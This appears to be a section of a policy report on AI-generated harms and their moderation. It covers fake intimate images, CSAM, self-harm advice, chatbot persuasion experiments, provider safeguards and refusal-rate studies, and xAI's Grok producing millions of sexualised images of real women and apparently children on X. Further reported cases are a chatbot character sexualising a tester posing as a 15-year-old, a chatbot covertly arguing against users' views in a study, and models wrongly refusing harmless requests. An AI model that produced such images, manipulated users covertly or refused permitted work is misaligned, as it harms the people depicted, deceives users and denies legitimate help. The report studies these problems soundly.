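Nobody can measure distress in the woman whose former colleague makes a picture of her and keeps it secret, because she does not know it exists. One could argue that he still wrongs her by using her body without her consent, or that he puts her at risk because he might post the picture or lose control of it. Someone who accepts only the argument about risk still treats circulation as the source of the harm, and has no reason to object to a picture that will certainly stay private. Premise 2 therefore depends partly on a moral judgement that no survey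 can settle.

The tools also affect girls when no one has made a picture of them. According to the IWF, the Children's Commissioner for England heard from girls who post less about themselves to stay safe. In a 2024 survey by Girlguiding, a British youth charity, 59 percent of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them. A platform can't undo this effect by removing posts, because the girls are reacting to what someone could make.

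Blackmail needs only one viewer. Girls have reported to the IWF that extortionists threatened them with manipulated nudes. In 2024 the IWF found a manual of more than 210 pages that explained how to persuade a child to send a picture in underwear, remove the clothing with AI, and use the result to extort real nudes. Report Remove, a British service, helps under-18s get nude or sexual images taken down. About a fifth of the reports of such images that children make to it involve digitally altered material.

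Platforms still have some influence over a blackmailer's threat to share a picture, because the threat depends on the chance that the picture will spread. If he sends the picture to his victim, she has the file she needs to register its hash, and participating services can then block it. This removes only part of the threat, since he can still send the picture directly to her parents.

Advice on self-harm can also do harm with an audience of one, but without any threat of publication. When someone posts such advice on a social network, any reader can report it. In a private chat with a model, the only reader is the person at risk, who may have asked for the advice. This follows from how private chats work and is not evidence of how often models give such advice.

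The IWF's evidence on sexual conversations with chatbots shows how a harm can happen without an audience. A tester posed as a 15-year-old girl on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. One character called her mature for her age and asked if she was a virgin. If she had been a real child, only she and the company could have known about the conversation.

### Child sexual abuse material

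Generating CSAM can do harm even if the person who makes the image never shares it, because each new image can use a real victim again. Offenders train adapters on photographs of real abuse, and the adapters produce new scenes with the same child. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whom an abuser photographed between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and adapters trained on her pictures are free to download.

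Images that depict no real child are more disputed. Some people have suggested that they could be a safe substitute for real abuse images. The IWF says there is no evidence for this and cites research by a Finnish charity. In a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who had viewed CSAM, 44 percent said that viewing it made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37 percent said they had sought contact. But the survey relied on self-reports from anonymous dark-web users and covered CSAM in general, not AI images. It also can't show whether viewing caused the contact or whether people already inclined to seek contact viewed more. The case against private creation is therefore strongest for images based on real children.

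Legislators and courts disagree about this too. According to the IWF, British law criminalises making and possessing the material. A US district court found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession, though not production. In negotiations over a new EU directive, the Council, which represents the member states, proposed an exemption for personal use.

The IWF has the best available count of AI-made CSAM, but it mostly measures circulation. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Sixty-five percent of the AI videos fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos the IWF assessed that year.

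The IWF counts a file as AI-generated abuse material only if it comes through a public report or the IWF's own searches, an analyst judges it realistic enough to treat like a photograph, and its source or metadata shows that AI made it. Convincing fakes without such signs count as ordinary abuse photographs. The count excludes files that stay on an offender's computer or move only through encrypted networks. The total may also depend on where and how hard the IWF looks. AI material remains a small share of everything the IWF handles, but the count doesn't measure how much people make and keep.

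Offenders appear to be increasingly sharing image-generating models as well as images. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models, including some that reproduce the likenesses of known victims. Someone who downloads a model can make any number of new images without visiting the forum again. Members of such forums also advise against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because a company's records could identify users.

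### Persuading one person at a time

Persuasion by chatbot is the best test of the claim that distribution is the main limit on harm, because a chatbot's message reaches its target without circulating. In experiments, AI has been very persuasive once a conversation has begun.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so that the researchers could subtract any change unrelated to persuasion. A typical conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes.

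The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had since received coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

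In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

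These experiments paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a suitable moment to argue its case. They built their own chatbot and let registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

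Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote, with a margin of error ranging from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth the size of the open one and only just distinguishable from zero.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw it mentioned. Lack of exposure was only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the arguments was about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a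 sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment made persuasion easier in some ways and harder in others. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. But they told the chatbot to be subtle and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also studied only one topic, and acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

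Reach is therefore limited in a private chat too, because it depends on what the user wants to talk about. The danger is greater when someone brings up a political subject and is willing to discuss it at length, which seems uncommon so far. Velez's team cites figures from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

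### The harms compared

| Harm | Does it need circulation? | What a distribution platform can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mass misinformation | Yes | Most of its reach, by removing, demoting or labelling posts and closing accounts |
| Spam and fraud | Spam does; a targeted scam needs one victim | Bulk uploads, fake accounts and links to scam sites, but not a cloned voice on the telephone |
| NCII | Not for blackmail; people disagree about a picture its maker keeps secret; sharing makes the harm much worse | Posts and reposts, once someone reports the picture or registers its hash |
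| CSAM | No, if it is based on a real child; people disagree about wholly invented images | Known files, and new ones that classifiers or users catch, but not files that stay on their maker's computer |
| Self-harm advice | No | Posts that contain the advice, but not a model's reply in a private chat |
| Personal persuasion | No, but it needs someone willing to talk | Automated accounts that message its users, but not what a separate chatbot tells them |

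The limits of platform moderation are clearest for harms that need no circulation, but a model may not be able to recognise those harms either. Narayanan and Kapoor at first listed both CSAM and NCII as exceptions to their rule that safety is not a property of the model. They kept CSAM because it is wrong however it is used, so a model should always refuse to make it. They withdrew NCII after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in a picture has consented. A model can avoid making NCII only by refusing all intimate images, which they consider acceptable, whereas refusing to write any email would not be.

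Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Despite their titles, both papers accept that a model should refuse some requests. Where a safeguard belongs depends on how much the conversation reveals. Someone who asks for a cloned voice may want it for a film or for a fraud, and the request can look the same. Someone who asks about self-harm may already have told the model how they feel, which gives it more context than it has when a scammer asks it to write an email.

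## How do model providers moderate what their models produce?

A model provider can intervene at six points. Before release, it chooses the training data, trains the model to decline some requests and writes its standing instructions. Once people are using the model, it can check each request, check each output and act against the user's account. Providers stop most plainly forbidden material, but they are much worse at distinguishing it from fiction, art and research that merely resemble it. Their limits also differ so much that one company's model may refuse nearly all the questions that another's answers.

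### Before anyone types a request

A model learns from examples, so a developer can weaken an ability by removing the relevant examples from the training data. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it removes child sexual abuse material from its training data so that its models do not learn to produce it.

Removing abusive images from the training data does not guarantee that a model can't produce them, because it can combine things it learned separately. Developers also have trouble checking whether the removal worked. For most harms, they hire people to try to make the model produce harmful output, which they call red teaming. American law forbids anyone to create or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even simulated CSAM for a test, so OpenAI cannot lawfully red-team its models by trying to generate it.

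The developer then trains the model to refuse. People or other models rate its answers for helpfulness and harm, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because refusal is then part of the model, it can take the whole conversation into account. But the model may also learn to react to how a request is worded rather than what it asks for. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) cites an earlier test in which models refused clearly safe requests because the wording resembled unsafe ones. Another test, covering 32 models, found that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

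OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), a public account of the model's tests and safeguards, shows how much added safeguards can increase wrongful refusals. OpenAI built an automatic test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures from its image generator. With only the filters around the model switched on, 4.5 percent of the forbidden requests succeeded, and the system wrongly refused 5.9 percent of the permitted ones. When the chat model could refuse as well, successes fell to 2.9 percent, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. The permitted requests in such a test probably resemble forbidden ones, so ordinary users would have met fewer wrongful refusals.

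### Standing instructions

A provider also places a block of text, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation. Users normally do not see it. It can set the model's tone, rule out subjects or describe the product the model is part of. The provider can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Companies that build apps on someone else's model write system prompts too.

The effect of these instructions depends on the model. Weidener's team gave five models 36 biology prompts under four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's two Claude models, but by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. With models like the latter three, an app developer can undo much of the provider's caution with a sentence or two, perhaps unintentionally.

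Providers can also set different rules for different users. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took the launch as an admission that the company could switch harmful behaviour off at will. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, reported that the promised guardrails were not working (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*), so it looks doubtful that OpenAI can switch such behaviour off at will.

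### Checking the request and the picture

The checks on live traffic are closest to what a platform does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes three. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image generator starts. A separate safety model then examines the text together with any pictures the user has uploaded, and can also stop the process. The same model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

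The middle check is the most likely to catch the man who uploads a photograph of his former colleague. OpenAI also checks uploads with hash matching and classifiers, as the platforms do. OpenAI (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation among the partners that supply its lists. Some users upload existing CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it, so OpenAI has to recognise old material as well as prevent new material.

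OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for the larger of the two Images 2.5 models:

| Type of prompt | Harmless image produced | Forbidden image blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
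| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

For sexual prompts, nearly all of the moderation happens in the filters. For political prompts, the model usually produces an image within the rules, so the filters have little to block. The 1.09 percent failure rate applies only to hostile prompts, and OpenAI does not publish how common those are. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. If one request in a thousand resembled the test prompts, about 33,000 forbidden images a week would get through.

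The card does not report how often the filters block harmless requests, so readers cannot tell from it whether the low failure rate came with more wrongful refusals, as it did in 2025.

Some wrongful refusals come from the policy itself. In March 2025 OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why the company was moving from blanket refusals to narrower rules. Its model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, and these refusals implied that the features were offensive. OpenAI also stopped deciding who was famous enough to need protection and instead let anyone opt out of being depicted. It kept stricter rules for minors. The new rules applied to all users at once.

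### Acting against accounts

OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. When the user is using another company's app, OpenAI notifies that company and gives it a chance to ban the person. If the problem persists, OpenAI cuts off the app.

In November 2026, OpenAI began warning people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning explains the consequences and points them toward help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and repeat violations can lead to longer suspensions or account closure.

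Acting against an account can catch a pattern that no single request reveals. It also makes a false alarm more harmful, because the user loses everything else they used the account for. OpenAI released a new classifier for abuse images on the same day. OpenAI estimates that it flags 48 percent fewer user uploads than the old one and finds about as many abusive images, so each flag is roughly twice as likely to be right. Even so, when the image-generation company fal tried it, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of its most confident flags as new CSAM, which is a good reason to have people review flags before accounts are banned.

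Bans are also easier to evade on a model provider's service than on a social network, because a banned user loses only a chat history, not an audience. OpenAI acknowledges that some banned users come back with new accounts, and it has investigators who look for them.

### What users meet

The best study of how providers moderate output in practice is *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025). In late 2024 they collected the policies of 14 American text and image tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney and Civitai. They then searched Reddit forums about six of the tools for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter", kept 1,123 relevant posts, and closely analysed a random 130, with 3,839 comments.

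The written policies of the 14 generative AI tools resemble those of social networks. They forbid much the same things, combine automatic filters with human review, and tell users that mistakes will happen. But 13 of the 14 have rules on output, 10 have rules on what users may type, and all 14 forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. Twelve also have rules on how people use the output afterwards, though the companies can hardly enforce them. The policies cover users' recourse less fully. Only five explain how to report harmful output in general, whereas social networks depend on such reports, and only five describe an appeal outside the courts.

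The posts showed the filters stopping pornography, scams and hate speech on all six tools, and users of three tools said they were glad of it. The complaints were more varied:

- On five of the tools, people reported that the filter stopped harmless requests. One said that ChatGPT's image generator rejected "headshot", the ordinary word for a portrait photograph.
- Decisions were inconsistent on five. A picture of Batman marrying Catwoman failed in Microsoft's Copilot, but one of two other comic-book heroes marrying went through.
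- On all six, users objected that the filters ignored context and treated horror, fantasy violence and romance as if they were real threats or pornography.
- On five, the explanations were useless. A user whose pencil sketch of a fox had vanished asked ChatGPT why, and it replied that it did not know.

One person got so many warnings that they stopped trying ideas, and then stopped using the tool.

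These figures count the tools that at least some users complained about, not the number of users who complained. The search terms also favoured people with complaints, since few people post to say that a filter didn't affect them. The posts therefore show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. They also date from before October 2024, so the specific failures may no longer occur. General problems, such as missing context, are more likely to have lasted, because they come from judging requests with little information about their purpose.

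### A wider range of answers

Social networks moderate posts that other people have already written, while a model provider acts before the content exists and generates that content itself. The provider can therefore answer only part of a question, tone down an image, or respond to a request for self-harm methods with a helpline. OpenAI's image generator altered its answers in this way when it produced harmless images from hostile prompts.

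An altered answer spares the user a refusal, but it can also hide the moderation. Some of the Reddit users noticed that models made their stories bland or cheerful and would not argue a contentious position, even where no rule forbade it. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' training, not to filters. Someone whose post disappears from a social network can often find out, but a user who gets a weaker story may conclude that the model writes badly.

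A model provider knows more than a platform about what the user wants, because it can read the drafts, the rejected versions and perhaps the reason for the request. It knows much less about what happens next, such as whether the user printed an image, sent it to the person it depicts or deleted it. It also doesn't usually hear from the people the output harms.

### The same question, different answers

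Refusal rates vary far more between models than most users could guess, since most use only one. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues measured this for biology with 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set poses the same protein-design task for three targets. In one set, the task is to design a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that the US government strictly controls. Such research is lawful, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might help neutralise it.

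The team gave each of 19 models every prompt five times, which produced 705 answers per model, and had three other AI models classify the answers. The most permissive model refused once (0.1 percent), and the strictest refused 667 times (94.6 percent).

A high refusal rate does not make a model careful. A better measure is how well it tells dangerous requests from harmless ones, for which the team used a statistic called Youden's J:

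J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 1 if it perfectly separates dangerous requests from the others. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions without getting any better at spotting dangerous requests. Three of the 19 models did not reliably refuse even the 15 extra prompts that the team thought every model should turn down.

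Refusals depended more on the company behind a model than on the country it came from. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 78. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code. Weidener's team concludes that they came from a layer around the model, not from the model's own assessment of each request. If so, a provider could quickly change its refusal rate without changing the model's weights.

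All five researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they treat refusals chiefly as an obstacle to automated research. Someone more worried about engineered germs might accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one harmful answer. The measurements remain valid, but they cover only one field, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The team cites a few comparisons in other fields, which also found wide gaps between models. An older Claude model refused 73 percent of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions asked in Chinese much more often than models from elsewhere did.

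### The adult mode that never came

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, Butts reports in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift*. He presented the change as part of a principle of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI first moved the launch to early 2026. It then delayed the launch again to put other improvements first, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In late March 2026, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

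The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several obstacles to an erotic version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to reverse that training reliably. When engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Investors expected little profit to offset the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

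Estimating users' ages, which OpenAI does from their behavior, was another obstacle. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT has 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have had access to the adult mode.

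In September 2026, ChatGPT still refused explicit requests and an option for adult content had no launch date, though OpenAI had not ruled it out, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). No launch has been reported since.

The request for erotica was lawful, and OpenAI's chief executive wanted to grant it. He backed away partly because the task was difficult and partly because people with money or a reputation at stake objected. OpenAI could promise the feature and then retreat without a vote of users or a change in the law. Users who wanted it could still turn to the many smaller, less closely watched companies that sell AI-generated adult content.

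### Marks that travel with the file

A provider cannot track a picture after the user saves it, but it can add a mark that others can read. OpenAI adds two kinds to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. The first is metadata attached to the file in an industry format called C2PA, which names the tool that made the picture. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered this record. The second is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind that hides a faint pattern in the image, invisible to people but detectable by software.

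A distribution platform's software can read these marks on upload and label the picture, without needing a classifier to estimate from its appearance whether it is artificial. The marks identify the tool that made a picture, but they don't show whether the picture is harmful. For example, they cannot show whether the woman in it agreed to it being made.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to put a machine-readable mark on generated sound, images, video and text. Generators that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, under an extension that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026. The Act exempts tools that only help with ordinary editing or barely change the user's input.

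Metadata is easily lost when an image is reposted, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and a platform that compresses uploads may discard it. A watermark in the pixels is copied along with them, so it should survive a screenshot, though heavy editing can damage it. OpenAI uses both for this reason and concedes that no single method is enough. A mark also helps only if someone looks for it, and most of the 40 social platforms in the earlier survey had no rules about doing so.

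An unmarked picture may be a photograph, a generated picture that has lost its mark, or the output of a downloaded model that never added one, so a missing mark does not show whether a model made it.

### Hosted models against the four tests

A few companies handle much of the traffic, so a regulator who wants to reach most people's use of AI knows which ones to contact. The traffic is less concentrated in the markets where moderation matters most. Adult content comes largely from small firms, some of which moderate very little. Gao and colleagues studied 14 tools but left the forum for one of them, NovelAI, out of their Reddit search because the tool moderated almost nothing.

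Providers can see the content they moderate better than platforms can, until the user saves the output. Their view is more limited when someone uses an app built on their model, because the provider sees the requests but the app's owner knows who sent them.

Providers have the most power to refuse requests when they host the model. Users cannot get an answer that the provider withholds, and the provider can choose to help fully, help partly or refuse. Because the same filter applies to everyone, the provider's mistakes affect as many people as its rules do.

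For many purposes, users can easily get around a provider's refusal. They can open another account, reword the request or try a competitor, and the gap between 0.1 and 94.6 percent suggests that a competitor will often answer biology questions. The user may have to accept a worse model, and any hosted service could keep a record of the request. For people with something to hide, that record may be the greater deterrent, as it is for the dark-web forum members who advise against hosted tools.

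## What happens when the generator belongs to a social platform?

A hosted model and a distribution platform usually belong to different companies, so each has a chance to catch what the other misses. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception because xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok has an account that replies publicly to users. From late December 2025, people used that account to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images, thousands of them an hour. xAI received the requests, generated the images and ran the site that published them. It did not introduce serious restrictions until mid-January, and Grok was still producing forbidden images in September.

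### A picture made and published in one reply

X has included Grok since December 2024. When a user mentions the Grok account in a reply, Grok answers publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. A man could find a woman's photograph on X and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the thread.

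*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok changed the making of fake intimate images on X. It used to take four steps: getting a tool, usually a nudifier, finding a photograph of the victim, generating the image in private, and finding somewhere to publish it. Each step took time or skill, and the last gave a platform its chance to intervene. On X, a person could do all of this with a single reply, often using a photograph the victim had posted there herself.

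The requests multiplied after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it, about 14 times as many. The counts are based on data from an analytics company that collects posts on X.

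### How many of the images were sexual?

Four groups made estimates, and they counted different things.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of over 20,000 images |
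| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million of 4.6 million (65%) |

Oh examined a day of posts from the Grok account. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported her hourly figure, and heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* adds that it was almost 100 times the output of five other sites combined. For the New York Times estimate, one AI model picked out the images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted, a second judged whether each was sexual, and people checked a selection. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*,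 CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images and, with help from AI, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million images.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. The Times counted only women and chose a cautious threshold, while CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The two totals average about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour. Both are above Oh's figure, perhaps because she counted more strictly or sampled a quieter day. All four estimates are in the thousands of images an hour, though they include any pictures that people requested of themselves, since none measured consent.

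The number for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the ages are guesses from appearance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 CSAM, but CCDH's category includes children in swimwear, and some of those pictures may fall outside the legal definition. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a higher share, 2 percent against CCDH's 0.5, but it counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

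### What X and xAI restricted

The first restriction came overnight between 8 and 9 January, when the Grok account stopped making images for anyone without a paid subscription. Gold, in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, found that other users could still reach the generator through an "edit image" button on pictures posted to X. The separate Grok app also still made images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the change as an attempt to use the abuse to sell subscriptions.

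On 14 January X announced a second restriction, which applied to paying users too. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked users worldwide from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, but blocked them from generating new pictures of that kind only in countries where such pictures are illegal. Neither block applied to Grok's app or website. By 19 March xAI had limited image generation there to paying subscribers as well.

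### What people could still make

After the January restrictions, Conger and her colleagues found that the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A reporter for The Verge tested Grok with photographs of himself, and it undressed him for free in the app, on the website and in its chat window on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account.

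Grok's website was supposed to be private, but Google had indexed some of the pictures users made there, and Wired found them through ordinary searches. They were more explicit than the ones on X. Researchers who recovered about 800 items judged that almost a tenth were photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual acts. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician there in June, along with public guides to bypassing the restrictions.

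Fontana's team made the most careful count of what remained on X. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and kept those in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations it could examine. One researcher then checked each flagged conversation and confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05 percent of those examined, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Relying on one person's judgement of what is intimate is a weakness, which the team accepted so that fewer people would have to look at the material.

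Most of these requests were for small changes. Sixty percent were for more revealing clothes, and 28 percent were for a particular costume, typically with a picture of the costume attached. The words of such a request can be innocent, so a filter has to consider them together with the photo being edited and the costume picture. OpenAI describes this kind of combined check for its own image generator.

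In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still enabling users to generate CSAM. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers this report alongside a New York Times experiment, which found that users were also still sharing CSAM on X, including some that authorities had already flagged. The second finding is more damaging for X as a platform, because hash matching is designed to catch material that has already been identified, and sharing such material doesn't require a generator.

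### The investigations

Authorities in more than a dozen countries reacted, but most of the formal cases are moving slowly. The table gives the last known status of the main cases.

| Authority | What it did | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Still giving updates on 14 October |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in early 2026 | No decision by 3 December |
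| Paris prosecutors | Widened an existing inquiry into X; searched its offices on 3 February; summoned Musk for 20 April | Musk stayed away, and prosecutors said they would continue |
| Data protection regulators, UK and Ireland | Opened investigations in February | Opened; no findings published at last report |
| Attorney general of California | Opened an investigation on 14 January | Opened; no findings published at last report |
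| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigated Grok's image generation | Found in June that it had broken Canadian privacy law |

Blocking got quicker results. Indonesia cut off access to Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced new safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. X imposed its broadest restriction on 14 January, within days of the first blocks and of Ofcom's announcement. Bad publicity was also at its height then, and nobody outside the company can say which of these prompted the restriction.

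Victims have also sued. They include Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, three teenagers from Tennessee, and the British MP Jess Asato. In June, Clubic reported that SpaceX, the Musk company that had by then taken over xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros in a filing to investors. xAI's own suit against Minnesota and the EU's new ban on nudifiers belong to *Which laws now reach the generator, and do they work?*

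### Content and capability

Regulators can make rules about content, such as requiring a platform to remove or label a post, or about capability, meaning what a service is able to do. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that platform law depends on keeping the two apart, because it assumes that users make the content and the platform only carries it. On X, the company's own software made the content. If regulators only delete posts and punish users, the article argues, they treat each image as a separate wrong while the model can still produce more, and their work grows with every new image. It calls for regulating what the model can do worldwide. An image generated where it is legal can show a woman in Britain and reach people she knows within minutes.

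X's record on removal supports the argument. CCDH found that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, a week after the sample ended, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported intimate images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

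The copyright result shows that X can remove pictures quickly when it has a strong enough reason, so a strict removal duty would have helped, but it would not have been enough. At 6,700 images an hour, the people in the pictures and their followers would have seen many of them before any moderator did, and a duty to remove posts would not cover pictures made in the Grok app and never posted. A duty on the generator alone would not have been enough either. Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem there goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post inviting people to see their neighbours undressed.

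X's rules for its generator and its rules for posts overlap, but they are still distinct. In January, X restricted the Grok account but not the Grok app. The app has no post to remove, so only a limit on the generator can help there. When people upload pictures to X that they made elsewhere, only removing the post can help. Both kinds of rule apply at once only when Grok posts a picture in a thread.

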